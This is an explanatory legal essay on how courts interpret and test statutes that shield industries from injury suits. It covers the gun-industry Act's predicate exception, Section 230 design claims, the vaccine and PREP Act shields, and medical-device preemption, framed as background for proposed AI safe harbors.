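# How Courts Treat Laws That Shield an Industry from Injury Suits, and What That Means for AI Safe Harbors

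## What a liability shield is and how to test one

A liability shield is a statute that bars or limits injury claims against a class of defendants. Congress has protected gun makers, vaccine manufacturers, airlines and the builders of small aircraft, and state workers' compensation laws protect employers. In 2020 and 2021, thirty states shielded businesses from suits over exposure to COVID-19 (Grey 2025, *Removing Torts*). In 2025 and 2026, legislators proposed similar protection for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

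The usual argument for a shield is that fear of lawsuits can stop people from doing useful but risky things, such as making a vaccine during an epidemic. The Congressional Research Service's survey *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020) identifies two drawbacks: injured people may go without compensation, and careless companies lose a reason to take care. Grey thinks these drawbacks are serious enough to justify a presumption against immunity, and criticizes legislatures for often granting it without finding out whether the industry needs it. After the September 11 attacks, for instance, Congress accepted the airlines' account of the danger they faced without checking it.

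Grey assumes that governments have the power to grant immunity and asks when they should use it. A court hearing an injured person's case has to decide whether the legislature had that power, and courts have sometimes ruled that it did not.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognized harm to a person or to property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The patient can sue for money. Most tort law is state law, and judges made much of it case by case (the "common law"), so a legislature that enacts a shield is usually limiting law that judges made.

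The usual injury claim is negligence. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered a kind of injury the law recognizes, and the breach caused that injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which normally rules out remote or unforeseeable harm. Bodily injury and property damage count as recognized injuries, but courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses such as lost revenue.

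A defendant breaches the duty by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes the standard definition from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute. The definition lists three main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome precautions would have been. The defendant's state of mind is not among them. Suppose the switch in an electric heater overheats and burns down a house. If a careful manufacturer would have tested the switch, this manufacturer was negligent even if its managers sincerely believed the heater was safe.

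Recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The Restatement defines it as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, though courts have never read the key terms of that definition consistently, as Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*. The owner of the burned house would now have to show that the manufacturer knew about the danger and sold the heater anyway. Without evidence of that knowledge, such as test records or internal messages, the claim fails even if the company was plainly careless. Many shields instead use "gross negligence," which some states define as close to recklessness and others as closer to ordinary carelessness.

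Strict product liability requires less, because the manufacturer's care doesn't matter. The plaintiff generally needs to prove only that the defendant was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect injured the plaintiff. One rationale is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can. The homeowner could lose a negligence claim because the manufacturer's testing was reasonable, but still win a strict liability claim because the switch was defective.

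A plaintiff who wins can recover compensatory damages. These include economic damages, for losses such as medical bills and lost wages, and noneconomic damages, for pain, grief and other losses without a market price. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages.

### Six kinds of shield

A legislature can limit such a claim at almost any point. Some shields bar the suit outright, and others only make it harder to win or reduce what the plaintiff can recover. Most are one of six kinds or a combination of several.

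A full bar abolishes the claim. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) prohibits "qualified civil liability actions" in every federal and state court. Broadly, these are suits against gun makers and sellers over someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. The prohibition also covers cases that were pending when the Act became law. Even this bar has six exceptions. According to Grey, plaintiffs have generally had success with one of them, the predicate exception, which allows suits against companies that knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of firearms.

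A raised fault standard lets injured people sue but requires them to prove something worse than ordinary negligence. Laws like Arizona's pandemic statute for health professionals generally protect a provider unless the provider's conduct amounted to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A patient injured by a doctor's ordinary carelessness recovers nothing, just as under a full bar. Heidi Li Feldman, a legal scholar whom Grey quotes, said that the state COVID-19 statutes essentially "do away with negligence law" for the people they affect and offer no replacement.

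A conditional safe harbor protects only defendants who have met stated conditions. Under the Child Safety Lock Act, which Congress passed as part of the gun-industry statute, a gun owner who secures the weapon with a storage or safety device gains certain protections from liability. This gives owners an incentive to secure their guns. How much the public gains depends on how demanding the condition is. If most defendants would have met it anyway, the law takes away victims' claims with little public benefit.

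A damages cap limits what a court can award without changing the claim or the fault standard. Caps often apply only to noneconomic damages, but some are broader. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited recovery in all the resulting tort suits against the airlines to their existing liability insurance, which was about $1.5 billion each for American and United.

A statute of repose sets a deadline for suing that runs from the sale or delivery of the product, whereas an ordinary statute of limitations usually runs from when the victim suffers or discovers the injury. A statute of repose can therefore bar a claim before the accident happens. In the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, Congress set the deadline at 18 years from first delivery for suits against manufacturers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats, other than those flying scheduled passenger services.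 A new part has its own 18-year period, which starts when it is installed. The Act does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration about a relevant fact, and it does not apply to claims for people on the ground, claims for patients on board for emergency treatment, or claims under a written warranty. It displaces state law only where state law would allow a later suit, so states can set a shorter deadline.

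An exclusive compensation scheme takes away the victim's right to sue and pays the victim in another way. Workers' compensation is the oldest familiar example. An injured employee collects benefits without proving that anyone was at fault, and generally cannot sue the employer. The federal vaccine program of 1986 is not exclusive, because people must first file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims but may then turn down the award and sue, although the defendant has various protections.

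The airline statute combines different kinds of shield. Besides the cap, Congress created a Victim Compensation Fund, and anyone who filed a claim with it gave up the right to sue over the attacks. Ninety-seven percent of those eligible filed, and fewer than ninety people sued instead.

### Why it matters which legislature enacted it

A liability shield can be valid in an act of Congress and invalid in a state statute, even if the wording is identical. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes valid federal law binding on state judges despite "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State". As Justia's *The Operation of the Supremacy Clause* puts it, conflicting state law has to yield when Congress acts within its powers. That includes state constitutions, so a plaintiff cannot defeat a valid federal shield with a right that only the state constitution guarantees.

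Unlike state legislatures, Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so a federal shield needs a basis such as the power to regulate interstate commerce. This is seldom much of an obstacle for a product that companies sell nationwide. The shield must also respect individual constitutional rights, including due process and equal protection.

A state shield must satisfy both the federal guarantees that bind the states and the state's own constitution. Many state constitutions contain provisions that give plaintiffs much stronger grounds for a challenge than the federal text does. A remedy clause guarantees open courts or a remedy for injury. A special legislation clause forbids laws that arbitrarily favor one group or industry. State jury clauses matter because the Supreme Court has not held that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in civil cases in federal court,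 applies to the states (Constitution Annotated, 2022), so it may not help a plaintiff challenging a state law. The wording of these clauses and the way courts read them differ from state to state, so a shield upheld in one state can be struck down in another.

### How hard a court will look

Two shields may face the same constitutional clause and fare differently because the court reviews one of them more strictly than the other.

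Under rational-basis review, a court asks only whether a law is reasonably related to a legitimate government interest. The Supreme Court called this standard "exceedingly deferential" in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks on pornographic websites. Most laws pass, but not all. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026) cites a 1985 decision that struck down a city's ban on group homes for people with disabilities because the ban rested on prejudice.

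Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest, that it is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive means would achieve it. According to the Supreme Court, laws almost always fail this test in practice. Intermediate scrutiny falls between rational basis review and strict scrutiny, and requires the law to be substantially related to an important objective.

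Under the federal Equal Protection Clause, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race and a few similar traits. They apply rational-basis review, the default standard, to a statute that treats gun makers or software companies differently from everyone else. State courts applying their own constitutions may be stricter, particularly where the state constitution makes the right to sue fundamental, so the choice of standard often decides a challenge to a state shield.

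How much of a liability shield survives a successful challenge depends on the form of the challenge. In an as-applied challenge, a party argues that the law is unconstitutional on the facts of its own case. If it wins, the shield still stands against other plaintiffs, at least those whose facts differ. In a facial challenge, the party attacks the law in all its applications, and a win removes the shield altogether. The party must ordinarily show that "no set of circumstances" exists in which the law would be valid, or that the law lacks any "plainly legitimate sweep", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). This test is hard to meet, but Fallon's *Facial Challenges* (2020) points out that facial challenges are the norm among constitutional cases at the Supreme Court.

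Severability is the question of what happens to the rest of a statute when a court finds one part invalid. Federal courts presume that the rest stays in force unless Congress would not have enacted it by itself. Caldera (2026), in *Regulatory Severability*, adds that a clause in the statute providing for this strengthens the presumption. Baude (2023), in *Severability First Principles*, explains that courts can also strike down the whole statute when the remainder cannot operate as a law. State courts apply their own versions of these rules to state statutes.

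Severability is especially awkward for a conditional safe harbor because the legislature has made a bargain. A statute might, for example, require companies to publish safety plans and protect those that do from negligence suits. If a court strikes down the protection, the presumption of severability suggests that companies must still publish their plans. A company could argue that the legislature would never have passed the requirement without the protection. Drafters can settle the question by stating in the statute whether each part survives if the other is struck down.

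### Six questions to ask of any shield

The order in which a court takes up these issues affects the result. Judges generally prefer to decide a case by interpreting the statute if that avoids a constitutional ruling, and when two readings are plausible, they may choose the one that raises fewer constitutional doubts. A plaintiff may therefore win without any court deciding whether the shield is valid. Other federal law is also worth checking early, because defeating a state shield doesn't help a plaintiff whose claim a federal statute has already displaced.

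1. Does the shield cover this claim? The answer depends on the definitions of the protected defendants, the products and the kinds of suit, and on the exceptions.
2. Does federal law displace the claim anyway? This is preemption, and it can happen under a federal safety statute that Congress did not write as a shield.
3. If Congress enacted the shield, does it satisfy the US Constitution? State constitutional rights drop out here.
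4. If a state enacted it, does it satisfy that state's remedy, jury and special legislation clauses? The federal guarantees still apply, but plaintiffs usually have better prospects under the state ones.
5. What do victims get instead? Some state courts treat a substitute remedy, such as no-fault compensation, as a reason to uphold a law that abolishes a claim.
6. Who can still sue? A shield against private injury suits may leave a state attorney general free to act, and it may not protect every company in the chain between the manufacturer and the victim.

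## Does the shield cover the claim? Exceptions and narrow readings

A plaintiff facing a liability shield usually argues first that the shield does not cover the claim. The plaintiff might dispute a definition, such as which companies the statute protects, plead facts that fit an exception, or recast the claim so that it concerns conduct outside the statute. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is the main example here, because courts have disagreed for almost two decades over the scope of one of its exceptions.

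### The text of the gun-industry shield

Congress passed the Act to stop lawsuits like Chicago's. In 1998 the city sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors, arguing that the industry had created a public nuisance (roughly, an unreasonable interference with public health or safety) that raised the city's costs for police, firefighting and its public hospital. Plaintiffs representing 30 states brought similar suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Congress heard testimony that the industry had spent more than $200 million defending itself. Opponents of the bill replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry.

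The Act's reach depends on how it defines the "qualified civil liability action" that it prohibits. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers lawsuits against makers and sellers over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, as well as administrative proceedings and suits against trade associations. It applies to governments and victims alike, whether they seek damages, injunctions or fines.

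Several of these terms have limits that a plaintiff can use. A gun maker counts as a "manufacturer" only if it holds a federal license, so an unlicensed maker cannot claim protection under that heading. The product must be a firearm, ammunition or a component part that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. "Unlawful misuse" means conduct that violates a statute, ordinance or regulation on the use of the product. If a gun goes off by accident and nobody broke such a law, the Act does not bar the injured person's suit.

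The definition then leaves out six kinds of action:

- a suit by a direct victim against someone convicted of transferring a gun for use in certain serious crimes;
- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to a person whom the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it) or for negligence per se (negligence that the plaintiff proves by showing a breach of a safety statute);
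- a suit against a manufacturer or seller that knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns, which is the predicate exception;
- a suit for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase;
- a suit for death, injury or property damage resulting directly from a defect in the gun's design or manufacture;
- a proceeding by the US Attorney General to enforce the federal gun laws.

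Victims of criminal shootings normally cannot use the defect exception to sue over a missing safety device, because the Act treats a deliberate, criminal firing of the gun as the sole legal cause of the injury. Negligent entrustment claims are available only against sellers, which excludes companies acting purely as manufacturers. Earlier versions of the bill would also have allowed suits over recklessness or gross negligence, under an amendment by Senator Carl Levin, but the final Act did not. Most victims who want to sue a gun maker over a crime are left with the predicate exception.

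To use this exception, a plaintiff must show that the company broke a statute, state or federal, that was "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, that it did so knowingly, and that the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Congress listed two examples. The first is making false entries in required sales records, leaving out required entries, or helping someone lie about a sale. The second is helping to sell a gun to a person whom federal law prohibits from having one. Congress did not define "applicable," and the most important disputes have been about that word.

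In an early case, *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the city sued gun suppliers under the state's general criminal nuisance law, which does not mention guns. A federal appeals court held that the Act barred the suit because the nuisance law did not fall within the exception. The court read the exception to cover three kinds of statute: those that expressly regulate firearms, those that courts have already applied to gun sales and marketing, and those that clearly implicate the purchase and sale of firearms.

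### A marketing claim in Connecticut

Eleven years later the Connecticut Supreme Court read the same words more generously. The plaintiffs represented the estates of nine people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, and the defendants had made, distributed and sold the rifle that the killer used. The trial court threw out most of the claims, and the state supreme court agreed that Connecticut law or the federal Act barred them. One theory survived by 4 votes to 3, according to *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Day Pitney. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had violated the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act by marketing the rifle to civilians for "offensive, military-style missions".

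That statute is a general consumer protection law, so the companies argued that it was not "applicable" to gun sales. The majority answered that "applicable" ordinarily means "capable of being applied", and that a law against unfair marketing can be applied to the marketing of guns.

The companies also relied on a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, under which a general phrase followed by examples covers only things similar to the examples. Both of the Act's examples involve laws specific to guns. The majority in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* declined to apply the rule, citing the history of the examples. Bills introduced in 2001 and 2003 had contained the same exception without them. In 2002 two snipers attacked people in the Washington area, allegedly with a rifle stolen from a dealer with lax inventory controls, and victims' families later won a $2.5 million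 settlement. Opponents said the bill would have blocked that suit. Its sponsors added the examples to show that it would not, and the majority concluded that the sponsors did not intend to narrow the exception.

The majority also cited two 2005 bills that would have protected fast-food companies from obesity suits. Both contained a similar exception, and according to the House report on one of them, a knowing violation of a state deceptive-practices law could qualify for it. This evidence is suggestive at best, since neither bill became law and a committee report on a food bill does not settle what Congress meant about guns. The majority acknowledged that Congress might have intended a broader immunity and invited it to clarify the statute.

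The court in *Soto* decided only that the families could proceed with the marketing claim. They would still have had to prove that the advertising contributed to the killings, which would have been difficult. No jury heard the case, because the families settled with the rifle maker's insurers for $73 million in 2022.

### Mexico and the limits of aiding and abetting

The US Supreme Court first interpreted the exception at length in June 2025. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor, mostly on the theory that they had negligently failed to keep their guns from reaching drug cartels. Everyone agreed that the Act's general prohibition covered this theory. To fit the exception, Mexico also alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted gun dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. Federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a crime as if they had committed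 it, so proving this allegation would have established the statutory violation that the exception requires.

Mexico alleged that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, refused to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to cartel members. One of its examples was a Colt pistol with the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata on it.

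The Court unanimously rejected the theory in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Justice Kagan explained that an aider and abettor must take an affirmative step to help the crime and must intend that it succeed. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough. She compared two earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy was guilty of helping a small-town doctor distribute narcotics illegally after it sold him thousands of morphine tablets a month, offered him special discounts and kept selling when the authorities warned it about sales to lawbreaking doctors. In the other, social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack merely because they knew that Islamic State supporters used their platforms and did not remove those users.

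Mexico's complaint was closer to the second case. It did not identify a particular illegal sale that any manufacturer had assisted, name the rogue dealers, or address the fact that manufacturers sell to dealers through distributors. Even on Mexico's account, the companies treated rogue dealers the same as everyone else. The missing controls were a failure to act, which rarely amounts to aiding and abetting unless the defendant had an independent duty to act. As for design, many law-abiding customers also buy military-style rifles and guns with Spanish names.

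Kagan added that if Mexico's theory fit the exception, the exception "would swallow most of the rule." Gun companies have since quoted this line. Bloomberg Law's *Scope of Gunmaker Liability Shield Left Unclear by SCOTUS Ruling* reports that Glock cited it when asking a court to dismiss a suit in Chicago. The article also reports that the law professor Linda Mullenix saw a "big concession" in the Court's acceptance that suits meeting the exception can proceed.

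Both readings are fair, because the Court ruled only on aiding and abetting. It did not decide which statutes are "applicable" to gun sales, or address proximate cause. Justice Thomas, concurring, thought the Act might require a court to have already found the company guilty of, or liable for, the predicate violation, in which case a plaintiff could not simply allege one. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* points out that plaintiffs mostly rely on allegations, so the exception will become much harder to use if later courts agree with him.

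### A statute written to fit the exception

New York's legislature took a more direct approach in July 2021, when it enacted section 898 of the General Business Law, which its sponsors designed to serve as a predicate statute. The law bars "gun industry members" from knowingly or recklessly endangering public health or safety in New York through unlawful or unreasonable conduct in making, importing, selling or marketing guns. It also requires companies to adopt "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent the unlawful possession, use and sale of their products, such as measures against theft and screening for straw purchasers (people who buy a gun for someone else while claiming that it is for themselves). The state attorney general, city lawyers and injured people can sue under the law.

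The National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade association, and fourteen of its members challenged the law before anyone had enforced it against them, and lost in July 2025. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that had decided the New York City case, held that section 898 expressly regulates firearms and so falls within the first of the three categories from 2008. The industry argued that a predicate statute must impose obligations as concrete as those in the Act's two examples. The court replied that Congress introduced the examples with "including", which normally signals illustrations, not a complete list.

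The industry's second argument was that section 898 reaches further than the federal exception. The exception requires a knowing violation and proximate cause, whereas section 898 also covers reckless conduct and does not expressly mention proximate cause. Because the challenge was facial, the companies had to show that the law had no valid application, and the court could easily imagine one. A manufacturer could knowingly skip background checks and illegally sell a gun to the person who then used it in a shooting. The court left open how to treat cases without proof of knowledge or proximate cause.

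Judge Jacobs agreed with the result but criticized the law as an attempt to get around the federal Act. He would have limited the exception to statutes resembling the two examples if the 2008 precedent had not bound him. He also expected defendants to challenge the law in individual cases, and thought trial courts should quickly dismiss suits that lacked proof of knowledge or proximate cause.

On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves section 898 in force. New York is already using the law against distributors of "ghost guns", untraceable weapons that buyers assemble from parts. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the state accuses one distributor, Indie Guns, of advertising its products as "unserialized", "unregistered" and "untraceable". These allegations describe a company's own deliberate conduct,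 so they look much more likely to meet the federal requirements than a general complaint about lax distribution. At least nine other states have passed laws intended to fit the exception.

### Does the exception swallow the rule?

The industry objects that a state can now undo the federal shield with minor drafting changes. Before 2005, cities sued the industry under general nuisance law. New York adopted a similar standard, added a reference to the gun industry and allowed such suits again. In a brief supporting the industry, Montana and 23 other states argued that the Act has no function if a legislature need only add "magic words like 'firearm manufacturer.'" They cited the established rule that courts should read an exception narrowly when a broad reading would defeat the main provision. They also pointed out that Buffalo and Rochester sued gun makers soon after New York's law took effect.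 Andrew Cuomo, the governor who signed that law, had said it would "right the wrong" done by the federal Act.

New York replies that Congress preserved suits over violations of a "State or Federal statute" and did not exclude statutes that states had not yet passed. In its findings, Congress objected to a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" expanding liability without the approval of legislatures, but a legislature passed section 898. The New York Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* also points out that, in the exception for people convicted of illegal transfers, Congress allowed suits based on a "comparable or identical" state felony law. Congress could have used that phrase in the predicate exception to keep states close to the two examples, but it did not. Justice Jackson's concurrence in the Mexico case also helps New York, since she described the exception as preserving duties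 that the people, "rather than the courts, had chosen to impose."

New York also argues that the shield still has meaning under its reading, because every plaintiff must still prove knowledge and proximate cause. It distinguishes two decisions the industry cited as contrary. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), a federal appeals court refused to accept California's general tort law as a predicate merely because the state had written it into its civil code. In *District of Columbia v. Beretta* (2008), the District's highest court rejected as a predicate a statute that made gun makers pay for injuries regardless of fault, since a company cannot "violate" a law that imposes no standard of conduct. Section 898 mentions guns and imposes duties, so neither decision squarely conflicts with the New York ruling.

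New York's reading of the text seems stronger. Whether the exception leaves much of the shield in place in practice will depend largely on what "knowingly" means when the underlying duty is to be reasonable, a question the Second Circuit did not have to decide. A manufacturer with no system for checking on the dealers who sell its guns certainly knows that it has none. If that knowledge is enough, the plaintiff needs to prove little more than ordinary negligence and causation, and much of the pre-2005 litigation could return. If the plaintiff must prove that the company knew its controls were unreasonable, few cases will succeed.

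The same statute could also change the outcome of a case like Mexico's. The Supreme Court treated the manufacturers' failure to police their dealers as passive conduct, which could not make them accomplices without an independent duty to act. Section 898 creates such a duty, so a plaintiff in New York can allege that the company itself violated the statute, without alleging that it was an accomplice. The federal requirements of knowledge and proximate cause would still apply, and a court could hold that the long chain of sales between a factory and a shooting makes the connection too indirect.

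### Section 230 and product design

Plaintiffs suing internet companies have relied mainly on recasting their claims to avoid Section 230 of the Communications Act. That section, enacted in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It has a few exceptions, including ones for federal criminal law and intellectual property, but none for negligence.

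Courts first read Section 230 very broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted ads for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number in them. Zeran received many abusive calls and sued America Online for being slow to remove the posts. A federal appeals court ruled against him even though the company had received notice of the posts, reasoning that deciding whether to remove a post is part of what publishers do.

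One way around that reading is to argue that the company helped create the content. Roommates.com required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and in 2008 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect those questions from housing discrimination claims. Another is to sue over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash alleged that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, encouraged reckless driving. The same appeals court let the case continue because the claim concerned Snap's design of its own app and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

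Recommendation algorithms are harder, since a company designs the algorithm but other people supply most of what it recommends, and appeals courts disagree about them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued because TikTok had recommended "blackout challenge" videos to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after attempting the challenge. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not cover them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the killer. A different appeals court rejected the suit because it found that she was still trying to hold Facebook liable for publishing other people's posts.

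Calling a claim "product design" is therefore not enough to avoid the shield. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the court that decided *Lemmon* rejected design claims by a man whom the dating app had matched with adults when he was fifteen, because it thought the duties he proposed would require Grindr to monitor or remove users' content. Later that year, the same court allowed part of a suit against Twitter by two victims of child sexual exploitation, including a claim that the platform had made it too difficult to report abusive images. Design claims generally survive in that court only if the company could address them without changing which user posts it publishes. A chatbot's answers raise a different issue, since no other user wrote them.

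### The vaccine shields

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 protects manufacturers from liability for "unavoidable" side effects if the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper directions and warnings. The statute does not define "unavoidable". In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the parents of a girl who developed seizures after a vaccination sued Wyeth after losing their petition in the federal compensation program. They argued that her injuries were avoidable because Wyeth could have sold a safer vaccine with a different design.

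The Supreme Court ruled for Wyeth by 6 votes to 2. Justice Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer can avoid almost any side effect by designing a different vaccine, so the word "unavoidable," which the statute did not define, would mean little if plaintiffs could always propose another design. He therefore took the design as given. Since the statute mentioned preparation and warnings but not design, he concluded that it barred all claims of defective design. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, would have left those claims open and required the manufacturer to show in each case that no feasible alternative would have prevented the injury.

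The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 is broader. When the federal health secretary issues a declaration about a threat such as a pandemic, the Act protects those who make, distribute or administer covered medical products, such as vaccines, against claims for loss "relating to" their use, even if the connection is loose. The main exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and a plaintiff must bring that claim in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

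State courts have often applied this language to injuries that had little to do with a defective product. A Nebraska patient sued over his care after developing pressure ulcers while on a ventilator for COVID-19. Bloomberg Law's *Nebraska Medical Providers Not Liable for Covid-19 Related Care* (2026) reports that the state's court of appeals held his providers immune in April 2026. In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), the Vermont Supreme Court dismissed a suit by parents who sued because a school clinic had mistakenly vaccinated their six-year-old after his father refused consent.

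North Carolina's highest court took a different view of similar facts in *Happel v. Guilford County* (2025). A fourteen-year-old boy went to a clinic at a school for a COVID-19 test. Clinic workers could not reach his mother for consent and, according to the complaint, vaccinated him over his objection. The court agreed that the PREP Act barred the family's claim for battery, an ordinary tort. But it allowed the mother and son to pursue claims under the state constitution for violating her parental rights and his bodily integrity, because it read the Act's immunity to cover only tort injuries.

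The Act defines loss as "any type of loss" and then lists examples such as death, physical injury and damage to property. The North Carolina court's narrower reading is open to question because the court could have treated those examples as illustrations, as the Second Circuit did with the examples in the gun-industry shield. That reading would have favored the defendants. Even if other courts follow the North Carolina court, plaintiffs may benefit only modestly, since private companies are seldom proper defendants in suits under a state constitution.

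### Drafting features that let claims through

Some of these disputes were predictable from the wording. When an exception describes a category and then adds "including," plaintiffs can argue that unlisted examples belong in the category too. Congress wrote more tightly elsewhere in the gun-industry shield. Its rule that a criminal shooting is the sole cause of an injury blocks most defect claims by shooting victims and leaves courts very little to interpret.

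Undefined terms carry a similar risk, though they don't always help plaintiffs. The Sandy Hook families' suit proceeded because of how the court read "applicable," and the Bruesewitz family lost because of how the court read "unavoidable." Courts' readings of "publisher" have let some suits proceed and ended others at different times. Such terms make the shield's scope hard to predict, and lower courts may disagree about them for years before the Supreme Court takes a case. Statements of purpose often fail to resolve the disagreement. In the New York litigation, both sides relied on the opening sections of the same Act. The industry cited the Act's stated aim of ending suits over criminal misuse, and the state cited its criticism of judges who bypass legislatures.

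An exception weakens a shield most when it depends on duties that others can create. Congress made the gun industry's protection conditional on obeying state statutes, and any state can pass a new one. A drafter who wants to prevent this can list the qualifying statutes, accept only those already in force on a certain date, or specify the kind of duty that counts. Each choice strengthens the shield but also prevents legislatures from using liability to respond to dangers discovered after the shield became law.

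## Does federal regulation displace the claim? Preemption

A claim that falls outside every liability shield can still fail because of an ordinary federal safety law. Federal agencies review drugs, pesticides and many medical devices before companies may sell them, and they set safety standards for cars. When an injured customer sues, the manufacturer often argues that it followed federal requirements. If federal law preempts (displaces) the state tort law behind the claim, the manufacturer wins. The result for the victim is much the same as if Congress had passed a shield, although Congress may never have discussed whether the industry deserved one.

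Preemption takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause that displaces state law on some subject, and courts decide how far the clause reaches. In field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts infer Congress meant to exclude state law. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law ("impossibility"), or when state law would obstruct Congress's goals ("obstacle" preemption). Obstacle preemption gives judges the most discretion, because they must decide what those goals were. Justice Thomas has long argued that the Supreme Court should abandon it.

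### How a jury verdict becomes a state "requirement"

Many express preemption clauses forbid states to impose "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. A state law that orders a warning label plainly imposes a requirement. Plaintiffs have argued that these clauses do not bar tort suits, because a company that loses a suit could pay the damages and go on selling the product as before.

The Supreme Court treats common-law duties as legal requirements that federal law can preempt. In the cigarette case *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), four justices reasoned that tort liability requires the breach of a legal duty, and that an award of damages can be "a potent method of governing conduct". In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that when a federal statute preempts a state's "requirements", the term includes common-law duties unless Congress indicates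 otherwise. He added that tort law deserves less protection from preemption than state regulation does. He reasoned that a regulator can weigh the lives a product saves against the deaths it causes, whereas a jury sees only the person the product injured, and "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court."

Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, thought it implausible that Congress had meant to block injury suits over medical devices. Congress introduced federal review of new devices before sale in 1976, after a series of device failures. The most conspicuous was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to 16 deaths by the middle of 1975. Women had filed more than 500 lawsuits over it, and Ginsburg found no sign that anyone in Congress wanted to end such suits. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but still voted with the majority, because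 the ordinary meaning of "requirement" covers common-law duties whether or not Congress had them in mind. By 2026, even the plaintiff in the Roundup case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, accepted that a tort duty to warn is a state labeling requirement. The parties argued over whether it differed from the federal one.

### Medical devices: full approval and the shortcut

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Two suits against the same manufacturer involving this clause had different outcomes.

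The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed in 1990. Her doctor blamed a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic had brought the lead to market through the 510(k) process, a shortcut for devices "substantially equivalent" to ones on sale before 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, comparing the new device with the old one without formally examining whether either was safe. It told Medtronic by letter that the clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval". The Court let Lohr's design claim proceed because the FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead without requiring it to take any particular form. The FDA's general manufacturing and labeling rules did not displace her other claims either,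 because they applied to almost all devices and did not address this one in particular.

Charles Riegel's catheter burst during a heart procedure in 1996, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. It had gone through the FDA's full review process, called premarket approval, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per device. The manufacturer of an approved device may not change its design, manufacturing or labeling in any way that affects safety unless the FDA agrees. The Court ruled against Riegel and his wife, concluding that approval imposes requirements specific to the device and that New York's negligence and strict liability law would add to them.

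The difference between the two processes matters in practice because few devices receive full approval. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the shortcut and gave full approval to 32.

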